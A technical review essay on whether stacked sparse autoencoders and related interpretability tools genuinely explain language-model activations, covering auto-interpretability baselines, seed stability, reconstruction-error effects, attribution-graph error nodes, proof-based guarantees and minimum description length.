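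Researchers could test whether the residual contains missing features by training several first-stage SAEs on the same activations, with different random starts and sparsity rules, and then a second stage on each residual. They would add each second-stage latent to the other first-stage SAEs and refit the strengths of all the active latents together. Refitting removes errors caused only by latents being too weak or too strong. Each added latent would replace the least useful active one, to keep the number of active latents (L0) the same. A latent that still reduced the error on new text in most of the other SAEs would be a good candidate for a missing feature. One that helped only its original SAE would probably be correcting that SAE's mistakes.

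All the SAEs could still share a bias, such as splitting "dog" into "labrador" and "dog, but not a labrador". Researchers could measure this by adding artificial features to the real activations before training. Some would be rare and independent, some would be active only when another was active, and some would form circles. Because the researchers would know which features they had added, they could count how often the procedure recovered one of them and how often it accepted an artefact. They could also measure how much of a missing feature ends up in the linear error and how much in the nonlinear error.

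The main result would be the share of the first residual's variance that the transferable latents explain, after correcting for artefacts the procedure is known to accept. If they explained most of it, the first SAE would mainly have lacked capacity, and adding more stages of the same kind would make sense. If they explained little, even though each stack's own second stage reduced its error substantially, the later stages would mostly be correcting errors specific to the earlier ones.

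## Whether later stages can be interpreted

Even if later stages find features that the first SAE missed, people have to understand those features before they add anything to the explanation. Gadgil and colleagues measured this with auto-interpretability scores, averaged over five training runs:

| Model | One SAE | Expanded SAE | Average of eight SAEs | Stack of eight SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
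| GELU-1L | 0.690 | 0.714 | 0.738 | 0.863 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.840 | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.852 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.799 | 0.814 |

The stack scored higher than a single SAE on all three models. On Gemma the lead is very small, though larger than the margins of error. On GELU-1L the lead is much larger, although the single SAE's score there is uncertain by 0.128.

Gadgil and colleagues conclude that a stack's high total L0 is a poor indicator of its interpretability. But the score is calculated for each latent separately, so it probably could not have detected a problem with total L0. To understand one token, a person still has to read every active latent in all eight stages.

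### What the average could hide

The scores cover whole stacks, and Gadgil and colleagues don't report them stage by stage. We can still estimate how the later stages did, because the first stage of a stack is just an ordinary SAE. If the sampled latents came equally from all eight stages, the last seven stages on Gemma had an average score of

$$\frac{8\times 0.814 - 0.803}{7} \approx 0.816.$$

For Pythia-160M, the same calculation gives 0.854 for the later stages, compared with 0.840 for the first. As a group, the later stages therefore seem about as easy to describe as the first.

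These averages could still hide a decline near the end. If stages two to seven on Gemma each scored 0.85, the eighth would have scored only 0.61. Such a decline would matter because the case for convergence depends on every stage being interpretable, however many there are. Engels and colleagues also found that latents trained on nonlinear error score about five points lower than those trained on linear error, which suggests that some parts of a residual are harder to describe than others.

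Gadgil and colleagues also compared descriptions of latents from the first and last stages, and concluded that the first stage captures broad concepts and the last captures specific ones. They give one pair of examples for each of four models. On Pythia-160M, the first-stage latent covers programming in general, and the last-stage latent covers terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". But the order looks reversed on GELU-1L, whose first-stage latent responds to the word "where" and whose last-stage latent responds to technical terms and symbols in scientific writing. On Gemma, the last-stage description combines numbers with words about documentation, permissions and experiments, which reads more like a list than a concept. Four pairs are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

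### Detecting and removing concepts

If later stages contain useful concepts, a classifier should be able to use them. Gadgil and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M with four tasks: judging the sentiment of product reviews, and identifying programming languages, news topics and the languages of parliamentary documents. They picked the latents whose average strength differed most between texts with and without the concept, then trained a classifier on those latents alone. Averaged over the four tasks, its accuracy was:

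| Latents used | One SAE | Expanded SAE | Average of eight SAEs | Stack of eight SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 74.3% | 75.8% | 74.6% |
| 2 | not reported | not reported | 77.0% | 78.7% |
| 5 | 83.5% | 83.4% | 78.8% | 83.9% |

With two or more latents, the stack beats the average of eight SAEs. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that several specific latents can together represent a broad concept. The average probably falls behind because its best latents are near copies of each other, so a fifth latent adds little to the first.

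With five latents, a single SAE comes within half a percentage point of the stack, so the seven later stages add almost nothing to the detection of these concepts. All four tasks involve broad concepts, so the later stages could still contain many good narrow features.

The stack did better at removing a concept. In this test, a classifier learns to distinguish two professions using biographies in which profession and gender are confounded, such as those of male professors and female nurses. The experimenters then delete the 20 latents most tied to gender. A score of 0 means the deletion didn't help the classifier on balanced data, and 1 means the classifier then did as well as one trained on balanced data. Averaged over four pairs of professions, the stack scored 0.67 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.49 for one SAE and 0.59 for the expanded SAE. On Gemma it scored 0.18, compared with 0.02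 and −0.04.

These averages combine very different results. On Gemma, the stack was the best method for three pairs of professions and the worst for architects and journalists, where it scored −0.53. On Pythia-70M, no method scored above 0.07 on any pair. Gadgil and colleagues don't report which stages the deleted latents came from, so it's unclear how much later stages contributed to the improvement.

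### What a good score proves

An untrained network has learned nothing, so the latents an SAE finds in it can't represent learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used untrained networks as a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies with random weights that matched the originals in mean and variance. They then trained TopK SAEs on both and scored 100 latents from each. To score a latent, they gave a judge model its description and passages with certain tokens marked, and the judge decided whether the marks fit the description.

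On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more on the smallest models. In another control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token. The scores fell to near chance. The test can therefore detect when latents have no consistent relation to the text, but when they do have one, it often can't show whether the relation comes from anything the model has learned.

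A simple calculation shows how random weights can produce readable latents. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where the sparse list $z$ records which words are present. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z,$$

which is the same sparse list with different directions. An SAE could recover latents for individual words from $Wx$ even though $W$ is random. Heap and colleagues did find that latents from random models tended to respond to one token or a few, such as "small" or "tasks". In trained models, latents in deeper layers responded to a wider variety of tokens.

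The residual in a stack could be readable for the same reason. If the first SAE makes a similar error whenever the token "tasks" appears, the second stage can learn a latent for that error. The description "the word tasks" would correctly predict where the latent is active on new text, even though the latent represents the first SAE's error and the first stage might already contain the model's knowledge of the word.

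Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In the baseline that came closest to ordinary SAEs, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They argue that such directions have essentially no chance of aligning with real features. But the constraint still allows a direction to have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$.

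The stricter baselines did worse. JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma explained about 60% of the variance when either the directions or the encoder was completely frozen at random values, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs. In a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an auto-interpretability score above 0.7. Across all the baselines, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting a concept from one latent, and in 20 of 30 on editing the facts a model recalls. Training an SAE clearly helps, but its score means little without a randomised baseline to compare it with.

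### A fair baseline for a later stage

A later stage should beat the matched-noise baseline on auto-interpretability as well as reconstruction, but this would prove very little because the baseline's auto-interpretability score should be near chance. Fresh noise has no relation to the text, so its latents have no correct descriptions. Latents also scored near chance when Heap and colleagues fed noise to a trained model.

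A harder baseline would use the same random vector every time a given token appears, with a different vector for each token in the vocabulary. A stage trained on these vectors could learn latents for single tokens and score well. If the eighth stage of a real stack scored no higher, its descriptions might only identify the current token. Researchers could also train a whole stack on a model with random weights and compare it with the real stack, stage by stage.

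The choice of test passages also matters. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a description as strongly supported only if it passes a test that includes hard negatives, which are inputs that resemble those that activate the latent but don't activate it themselves. For a latent that seems to respond to "tasks", these would include passages where the word appears but the latent is inactive. If the latent has a subtler meaning, it would need a better description to pass. Hard negatives would help most at later stages if latents there are more specific, as Gadgil and colleagues suggest.

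### Latents that change with the random seed

Two SAEs can both have readable latents and still learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize overall similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a pair as shared if it appeared in both pairings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

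Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of each one's latents had no counterpart in the other eight. Unshared latents had lower auto-interpretability scores on average, but many had good descriptions. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865, although its partner in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

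Agreement depends heavily on the size and design of the SAE. The 94% agreement that Leask's group found was between SAEs with only 3,072 latents. Within a single study, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that matches fell from 91.8% at 512 latents to 54.5% at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell as more latents were active per token and rose with longer training. SAEs with the original sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs.

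More training data can make latents more reproducible without making them easier to describe. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Auto-interpretability scores didn't rise consistently with more data, and in some settings they were higher for the smaller samples.

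By this standard, the boosted stacks do well. Gadgil and colleagues report a stability score of 0.583 for the stack on Gemma, almost the same as a single SAE's 0.581, while random directions would score only about 0.1. The later stages must therefore be about as reproducible as the first, on average. This is unexpected if they mainly contain rare features, because *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that frequent features tend to recur across seeds and rare ones vary substantially.

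One possible explanation is that later stages repeat earlier ones. In the stability score, a latent can match one from any stage of another stack. If a sparsity penalty makes a first-stage latent too weak, the next stage may learn a faint copy of it, and this copy would match the first-stage latent in another run. To measure how reproducible the new content is, one could remove latents that resemble an earlier latent in their own stack, then match the rest only with latents from the same stage of another stack.

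### What the levels of a quantizer mean

RVQ, which codes each residual with another codebook, offers some evidence about whether later levels carry a recognisable kind of information. In SpeechTokenizer, a 2023 speech codec, the first level mostly carries the spoken content, and the later levels add the speaker's voice and acoustic detail. But the designers imposed this order by training the first level to match the output of HuBERT, a separate speech model whose representations capture much of the content. Training on squared error alone would not specifically push a codec to encode words before voice, because each level would learn to encode whatever reduces the error most.

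TIGER, a recommender system from the same year, is closer to an ordinary stack. For each product, it turns text listing the title, price, brand and category into a vector, then codes that vector with RVQ. Products with the same first code tend to belong to the same broad category, such as hair care, and later codes divide them more finely. The quantizer's input already contained the category, but training did not require the first code to capture it. The coarse-to-fine order probably arose because differences between categories account for much of the variation in the vectors.

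In such a system, a later code may be readable only in combination with earlier ones. The second codebook is the same for every first code, so one of its entries might separate shampoos from conditioners among hair products and do something unrelated among perfumes. A description of that entry alone would be vague, but each pair of codes could have a clear meaning. Later SAE latents could have the same problem, as in the time-of-day circle, where one leftover appears at both 00:45 and 11:15. The auto-interpretability test could allow for this by showing the judge which first-stage latents are active. The stack might then be more readable than its separate scores suggest, but each description would be longer.

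### Described or used

A latent can be described accurately even if it plays no part in the model's computation. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) examined how these two properties are related, using 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 from different random starts. It called a latent stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

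The unstable latents also had descriptions, but these were often superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. Unstable latents were active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Deleting the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

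The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same part of activation space in every run, so they weren't simply noise. For example, if activations vary freely within a plane, one SAE may describe them with a horizontal and a vertical direction, and another with two diagonals. Both descriptions can be accurate, but neither pair of directions is more real than the other. A later stage could likewise find a genuine region of activation space and divide it arbitrarily. The region would then be a better unit of explanation than the latents.

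To test whether the model uses a latent, researchers can change its strength and see how the predictions change. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the residual. If a latent has direction $d$ and its strength changes from $z$ to $z'$, the edited activation is

$$a' = a + (z' - z)\,d.$$

Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction would also delete the residual, so researchers couldn't separate the effect of the edit from the effect of losing the residual. In a stack, researchers should also hold the strengths at later stages fixed. Otherwise those stages would receive a different residual, and their outputs might partly cancel the edit or add to it.

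Even a successful edit may not show what the model normally does. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues, which can be illustrated with an activation made of two numbers. Suppose the first number is $1$ for one concept and $-1$ for another, but has no effect on the next layer. The second number is always $0$ on real text, but changing it would affect the next layer. The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ distinguishes the two concepts perfectly. If we start with $(1, 0)$ and replace its component along this direction with the component from $(-1, 0)$, we get $(0, -1)$. This edit changes the model's output, but only through the second number, which the model never uses on real text.

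This could be a particular problem for later stages. Their latents describe small parts of the activation, so an edit may need to make them much stronger than they ever are on real text before the predictions visibly change. Keeping to natural strengths would reduce this risk, but the effect of any one latent might then be too small to measure. Researchers could instead edit a group of later-stage latents together, which would show whether the model uses the group but not what each latent contributes.

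## Whether a smaller residual means the behaviour is explained

Later stages describe small parts of an activation, but a small part can have a large effect on what the model does. A stack with almost no reconstruction error may therefore still leave some of the behaviour unexplained.

### Why small errors can matter

Suppose we put the reconstruction in place of an activation, so that the rest of the model runs without the residual $r$. The KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones is zero when $r$ is zero, and it is never negative. For a small residual it is therefore roughly a weighted sum of squares,

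$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\sum_i h_i\,r_i^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the part of the residual along direction $i$ and $h_i$ is the sensitivity of the predictions to that direction. FVU adds up the same squares but gives every direction the same weight.

In a hypothetical model with only two directions, activations have variances of 99.9 and 0.1 along them, with sensitivities of 0.001 and 10 respectively. A stage that reproduces only the high-variance direction has an FVU of 0.1%, but by this formula it changes the predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.5. A stage that reproduces only the low-variance direction has an FVU of 99.9% but an average KL divergence of 0.05, a tenth as large.

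End-to-end SAEs are deliberately closer to the second case, because they are trained to preserve the model's predictions rather than its activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) note in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that such SAEs generally have a high squared error and a low KL divergence.

A modest rise in reconstruction error can also accompany a large loss of behaviour. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies crosscoders, which resemble SAEs but use one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers. In a small model trained on children's stories, a training penalty that made the latents easier to analyse raised the reconstruction loss by about 20%, but in the model's second layer the crosscoder recovered only half as much of the prediction loss as it did without the penalty.

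Averages can also hide failures. Suppose a behaviour occurs on one token in 100,000, and the reconstruction raises the model's loss on that token by 5. The average loss rises by 0.00005. If deleting the activation would raise the average loss by 10, loss recovered is still 0.999995, which rounds to the 1.0000 that the boosted SAEs scored on Gemma. It would still round to 1.0000 if the failure were ten times as common.

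Prediction loss depends only on the probability of the token that comes next. If the original and altered models both give that token 50%, their losses are identical, even if the original puts the other 50% on "yes" and the altered model puts it on "no". KL divergence would detect this change, but an average KL divergence can still miss a rare one. A researcher looking for rare behaviour has to test the reconstruction on text where that behaviour occurs, which is difficult if nobody knows what the behaviour is.

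### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions, then with random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions far more, with a KL divergence roughly two to four and a half times as high. If SAEs systematically lose the information that most affects the model's predictions, FVU understates how much of the behaviour is unexplained, and a stack could keep lowering FVU without fixing the worst errors.

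The comparison depends on what counts as a random error, though. Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than others. Suppose activations with 768 entries varied in only 100 dimensions, and the model was equally sensitive to all 100 and ignored the rest. A random error would have about 13% of its squared length in those dimensions, while an SAE's error could lie entirely within them. At equal length, the SAE's error would then do nearly eight times the damage, even if the SAE had no tendency to lose the important parts.

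In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the model's predictions sooner than moving it towards a random vector drawn from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. They didn't test SAE errors.

Lee and Heimersheim later found a flaw in this baseline. Moving from one activation towards another also subtracts some of the original activation. That subtraction has a large effect, and an SAE error doesn't necessarily include it. They therefore used the difference between two random vectors with the right covariance, neither of which involves the original activation. With the new baseline, the difference between real and random directions mostly disappeared. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier report expressing less confidence in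 its result about directions.

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's test with the fairer random errors. These generally did about as much damage as the SAE errors, and at layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs with a range of L0s, but the match varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues describe the effect as having disappeared, while Lee and Heimersheim are more cautious and say the differences between layers still need explaining.

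I think the fairer baseline convincingly answers the claim that SAE errors are abnormal, but that doesn't make them harmless. An SAE error still changes the model's predictions about as much as an ordinary difference of the same length between two activations, and much more than an error that falls mostly in directions the model hardly uses. This result is also an average over about two million tokens in GPT-2 small, so a few errors could still be very damaging.

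The same test would be useful at each stage of a stack. Researchers could replace the remaining residual with random vectors of the same length and covariance, and compare how each affects the model's predictions. If the real residual affected them much more than the random vectors did, the stack would be missing something specific that the model uses, however low its FVU.

### Error nodes

Researchers who trace how a model computes a particular answer can't drop the residual, because the model might then give a different answer. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep it as part of the explanation. They write each activation as the exact sum of its SAE reconstruction and the residual, and draw a graph with a node for every active latent and an "error node" for every residual.

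Their SAEs for Pythia-70M left between 1% and 15% of the variance unexplained. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". To find the relevant circuit, they estimated how much each node affected the choice and kept those above a threshold. They then fixed all the other nodes at their average values and measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

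where $m$ is the model's average preference for the correct verb, $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node fixed. This has the same form as the economists' measure of completeness, applied to one behaviour.

Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. But some of the nodes in these circuits were error nodes. Removing the errors in the running activation severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach, while removing the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. So a residual with at most 15% of the variance contained something the model needed for this task.

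The SAE errors weren't enough on their own, either. Deleting a few important nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the errors left in place. It seems that either the latents and the residual handled different parts of the task, or the latents depended on the residual to keep the activation close to its normal range.

### How much influence passes through the errors

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues use a similar approach on larger models at Anthropic. They train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the activation at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They then replace every MLP with these predictions to get a "replacement model", which keeps the original attention layers.

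On an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million latents, an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would presumably be higher on easier text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents, 235 of them active, had an error of 21.7%.

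To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the error back at every layer and hold the attention patterns fixed. This produces a local replacement model whose output matches the original's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same technique, points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. The errors appear in the resulting "attribution graph" as nodes that influence later nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a researcher can't trace an answer back past them.

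Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to each node that comes from latents or input tokens rather than error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

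The length of the chains explains much of this difference. If error nodes supply 20% of the influence at every step, one step back leaves 80% explained, two leave 64% and three leave 51%. On a different example prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps through the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 through the ordinary transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$, close to the reported replacement scores. The figures come from two prompts, so the agreement may be partly luck.

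Shorter paths can also leave out real steps. On one prompt, the ordinary transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed this into a single early step. If the model performs the computation gradually, the graph with the better score describes it less accurately.

Even a high score doesn't mean people have understood the latents. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions of the two scores from Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring latents. These versions count latents as unexplained, much like errors, unless someone has placed them in a group. Researchers also prune their graphs to make them readable. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

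Errors sometimes hide what caused a behaviour. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware obfuscated with scrambled spelling and capital letters, it refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Errors were only one reason for the failures. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to some words rather than others, which is sometimes the most important step.

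### How errors build up across layers

Loss recovered usually tests a reconstruction at one layer at a time. Explaining a whole model requires reconstructions at every layer, and their errors can add up. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers. If the reconstruction at each one independently preserved the model's prediction on 97% of tokens, all of them together would preserve it on

$$0.97^{26} \approx 45\%$$

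of tokens. To preserve 90%, each layer would need to preserve about 99.6%.

The calculation assumes independent failures only to keep the arithmetic simple. If all 26 reconstructions failed on the same tokens, 97% of predictions would be preserved, and if no two failed on the same token, only 22% would. Engels and colleagues found that SAEs of different sizes reconstruct the same tokens poorly, which suggests that failures overlap, at least within a layer. The errors also interact, because a reconstruction at one layer changes the input to the next, where the SAE or transcoder receives activations unlike those it was trained on.

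Later layers may also correct small errors. When Heimersheim and Mendel rotated one of GPT-2's real activations in random directions, the predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random points instead, they found no such plateau. They suggest that networks which store many features in few dimensions need some way to suppress interference, which would also remove some reconstruction error. A commenter on the report replied that other explanations also fit the results.

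Ameisen and colleagues measured the build-up more directly by making the same changes to activations in a local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

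The local replacement model had no residual on the original prompt because its error nodes added back whatever the transcoders missed. But those error nodes stay fixed when something upstream changes, while the real MLP's output changes in ways that the transcoder doesn't predict. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, which left a smaller residual, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects of upstream changes and much worse at predicting their size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the problem with size comes partly from holding the model's normalisation steps fixed.

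### Proofs as a test of an explanation

A stricter test is whether an explanation is good enough to prove something about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied this test to 151 small transformers they had trained on a very simple task, outputting the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention layer and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

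One can prove a model's accuracy by running it on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million, but this requires no understanding and quickly becomes impossible for longer inputs. An explanation should allow a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found that the models pay about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next smaller one, then copy the number that gets the most attention. They used this to design 102 proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy. Some of the results were:

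| Proof | Computation (operations) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Split the model into its main paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Same, without a trick for separating large and small variation | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy takes about four million times less compute than running every input. Using more of the explanation cuts the compute by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee to 70.2%. Both guarantees can be lower than the model's actual accuracy, because a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible, which Gross and colleagues call a "pessimal ablation".

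Under this assumption, even a tiny residual can greatly weaken the guarantee. The models have a direct path from the last input number to the output that contributes almost nothing to their accuracy. When the proof used a simplified version of this path and bounded the residual by a generic method, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 17 million inputs. A method that took the residual's structure into account raised it to 63% with about the same amount of computation, although the residual was the same size.

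Gross and colleagues found the same problem when they simplified several matrices that the model multiplies together. Each simplification had a small error, and so did a direct simplification of the product. But when they assumed that the separate errors combined in the worst way, the bound they proved on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They call this problem compounding structureless errors, and suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

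The crosscoder paper shows how this works over many layers. If $\varepsilon^l$ is the largest possible error at layer $l$, $K^l$ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two activations, and $\tau^l$ is the new error that the explanation adds there, then

$$\varepsilon^l \le K^l\varepsilon^{l-1} + \tau^l.$$

Suppose each of 26 layers adds an error of 0.01. If no layer enlarges the error it receives, the total error is at most 0.26, and would typically be about 0.05 if the errors point in random directions. If every layer can double the error it receives, the limit is about 670,000. Real errors may be far smaller, but a proof has to allow for that much error unless it can show why they are smaller. *Interactions between crosscoder features* obtained meaningful limits within single MLP layers but none for a full model.

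Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also look for guarantees, but one layer at a time. They prove an upper bound on the error of an SAE or transcoder over a whole region of activations around a sentence and its paraphrases, rather than averaging the error over ordinary text. On GPT-2, the bounds grew in later layers. The largest errors they actually found grew too, so this wasn't only because the bounds overestimated the error.

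They also tested whether the latents stay the same when the wording changes. When an attack swapped one word for a synonym, the overlap for GPT-2's SAEs was equivalent to keeping about 11 of the 20 strongest latents, compared with 17 or 18 for Gemma 2 2B's. Some of this change is legitimate, because the same kind of swap changed GPT-2's own next-token prediction 21% of the time. One of GPT-2's SAEs, specially retrained, had a proven error limit about 90% lower and used 81% fewer active latents. Even then, only two or three of its top 20 latents were guaranteed to stay there, so a much smaller worst-case residual didn't guarantee a stable description.

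Worst-case guarantees matter most to someone who wants to rule out a hidden goal. As a compromise, Gross and colleagues suggest that future work replace worst-case assumptions about the residual with assumptions about its typical behaviour. That would make longer explanations usable, but the conclusion would only be as reliable as the assumption that the residual contains nothing unusual.

### Fitting the stages to behaviour

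Another option is to fit each stage to what the model outputs, so that the residual is the unexplained part of the behaviour itself. Statisticians already build interpretable predictors this way. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, published in 2013, Lou and colleagues describe a model called GA2M, which has the form

$$\hat y = \beta + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in S} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

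The method first fits a curve for each input variable. It then freezes them, ranks all pairs of variables by how much of the residual each could explain, and adds terms for the best pairs. A person can plot every term as a curve or a heat map. On several real data sets, these models predicted almost as well as the best unrestricted ones.

The restriction to pairs keeps the terms readable but limits what they can explain. Suppose six inputs are each 1 or −1 at random, and the output is $x_1 + x_2x_3 + x_4x_5x_6$. The curves explain a third of the variance and the pairs explain another third. The last term is uncorrelated with every function of one or two inputs, so adding more pairs would not reduce the remaining third. Lou and colleagues' results suggest that interactions among three or more inputs mattered little in the data sets where GA2M did well. A language model's input is a long sequence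 of tokens, and there is no reason to expect the meaning of a sentence to depend on words only one or two at a time.

"Route, Interpret, Repeat", a 2023 method by Shantanu Ghosh and colleagues, divides the cases instead of the output. It starts with a trained image classifier and a list of concepts that people can recognise, such as the colour of a bird's wing. A selector chooses images that a simple model, called an "expert", can handle. The expert learns to reproduce the classifier's answers on those images using logical rules about the concepts. A flexible residual network handles the other images. The method repeats these steps on that network, with a new selector and expert each time, until the experts cover as many images as the researchers want or the remaining ones are too hard.

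Ghosh and colleagues report that the experts together kept the original classifier's performance, and that the images left to the residual network were the harder ones. Such a result should be judged on both coverage and accuracy. Suppose three experts each take half of the images they receive, covering 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the total. If each matches the original classifier on 98% of its images, the experts correctly account for about 86% of all the classifier's answers. The residual network handles the other 12.5%, so the full system could agree with the classifier more often, but the residual network's answers would have no readable explanation.

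Adding an expert therefore improves the explanation only if simple rules can handle some of the remaining cases, which get harder each time. The hard cases could be the ones a safety researcher most wants to understand. On the other hand, explaining an image requires only one expert's rule and the selectors' decisions that led to it, whereas each new SAE in a stack usually adds active latents to the explanation of every token.

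## Whether the stack stays shorter than the model it explains

A stack that adds active latents at every stage can lower its error simply by growing. With enough stages, its description of each token's activation will be longer than the activation itself, and its dictionaries will hold more numbers than the network. Convergence therefore counts as explanation only if the total description, including the dictionaries and the remaining error, stays short.

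### Two-part codes

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a standard statistical way to penalize a model for its length. Under MDL, the best model is the one that gives the shortest message from which a receiver could rebuild the data. The message contains the model and any details the model doesn't supply. For example, if 1,000 measurements lie close to a straight line, the message can describe the line once and then list each measurement's small deviation from it. A curve through every point would leave no deviations, but describing the curve could take as many numbers as the measurements themselves.

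Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this principle to SAEs. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the active latents for each token, and the receiver rebuilds the activations to within a fixed error. For a dictionary of $D$ latents, with $B$ bits for each strength, the cost per token is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

One SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, 65 of them active per token. If each active latent's strength takes 7 bits, describing an activation takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending its 768 values directly at the same precision. The comparison favors the SAE because its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance. A dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would need only one active latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this would take 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about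 2,000, with 1,999 bits to identify the entry and 7 for its strength. That is still more than the SAE needs, so a sparser code can be longer.

They tested the principle on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs that had the same reconstruction error but different widths and numbers of active latents. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and wide ones with few active latents learned something close to whole digits. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. This is encouraging, since a person might choose the same parts, but the test used only one small data set. The method also takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to train many SAEs to find the one with the shortest description.

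Length alone can't show which explanation is readable. A language model's weights and input text determine its activations, so a sender could transmit the network once and then only the text, and the receiver could compute every activation exactly. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so each token would take at most 18 bits. Over enough text, no stack of SAEs could encode the activations in as few bits.

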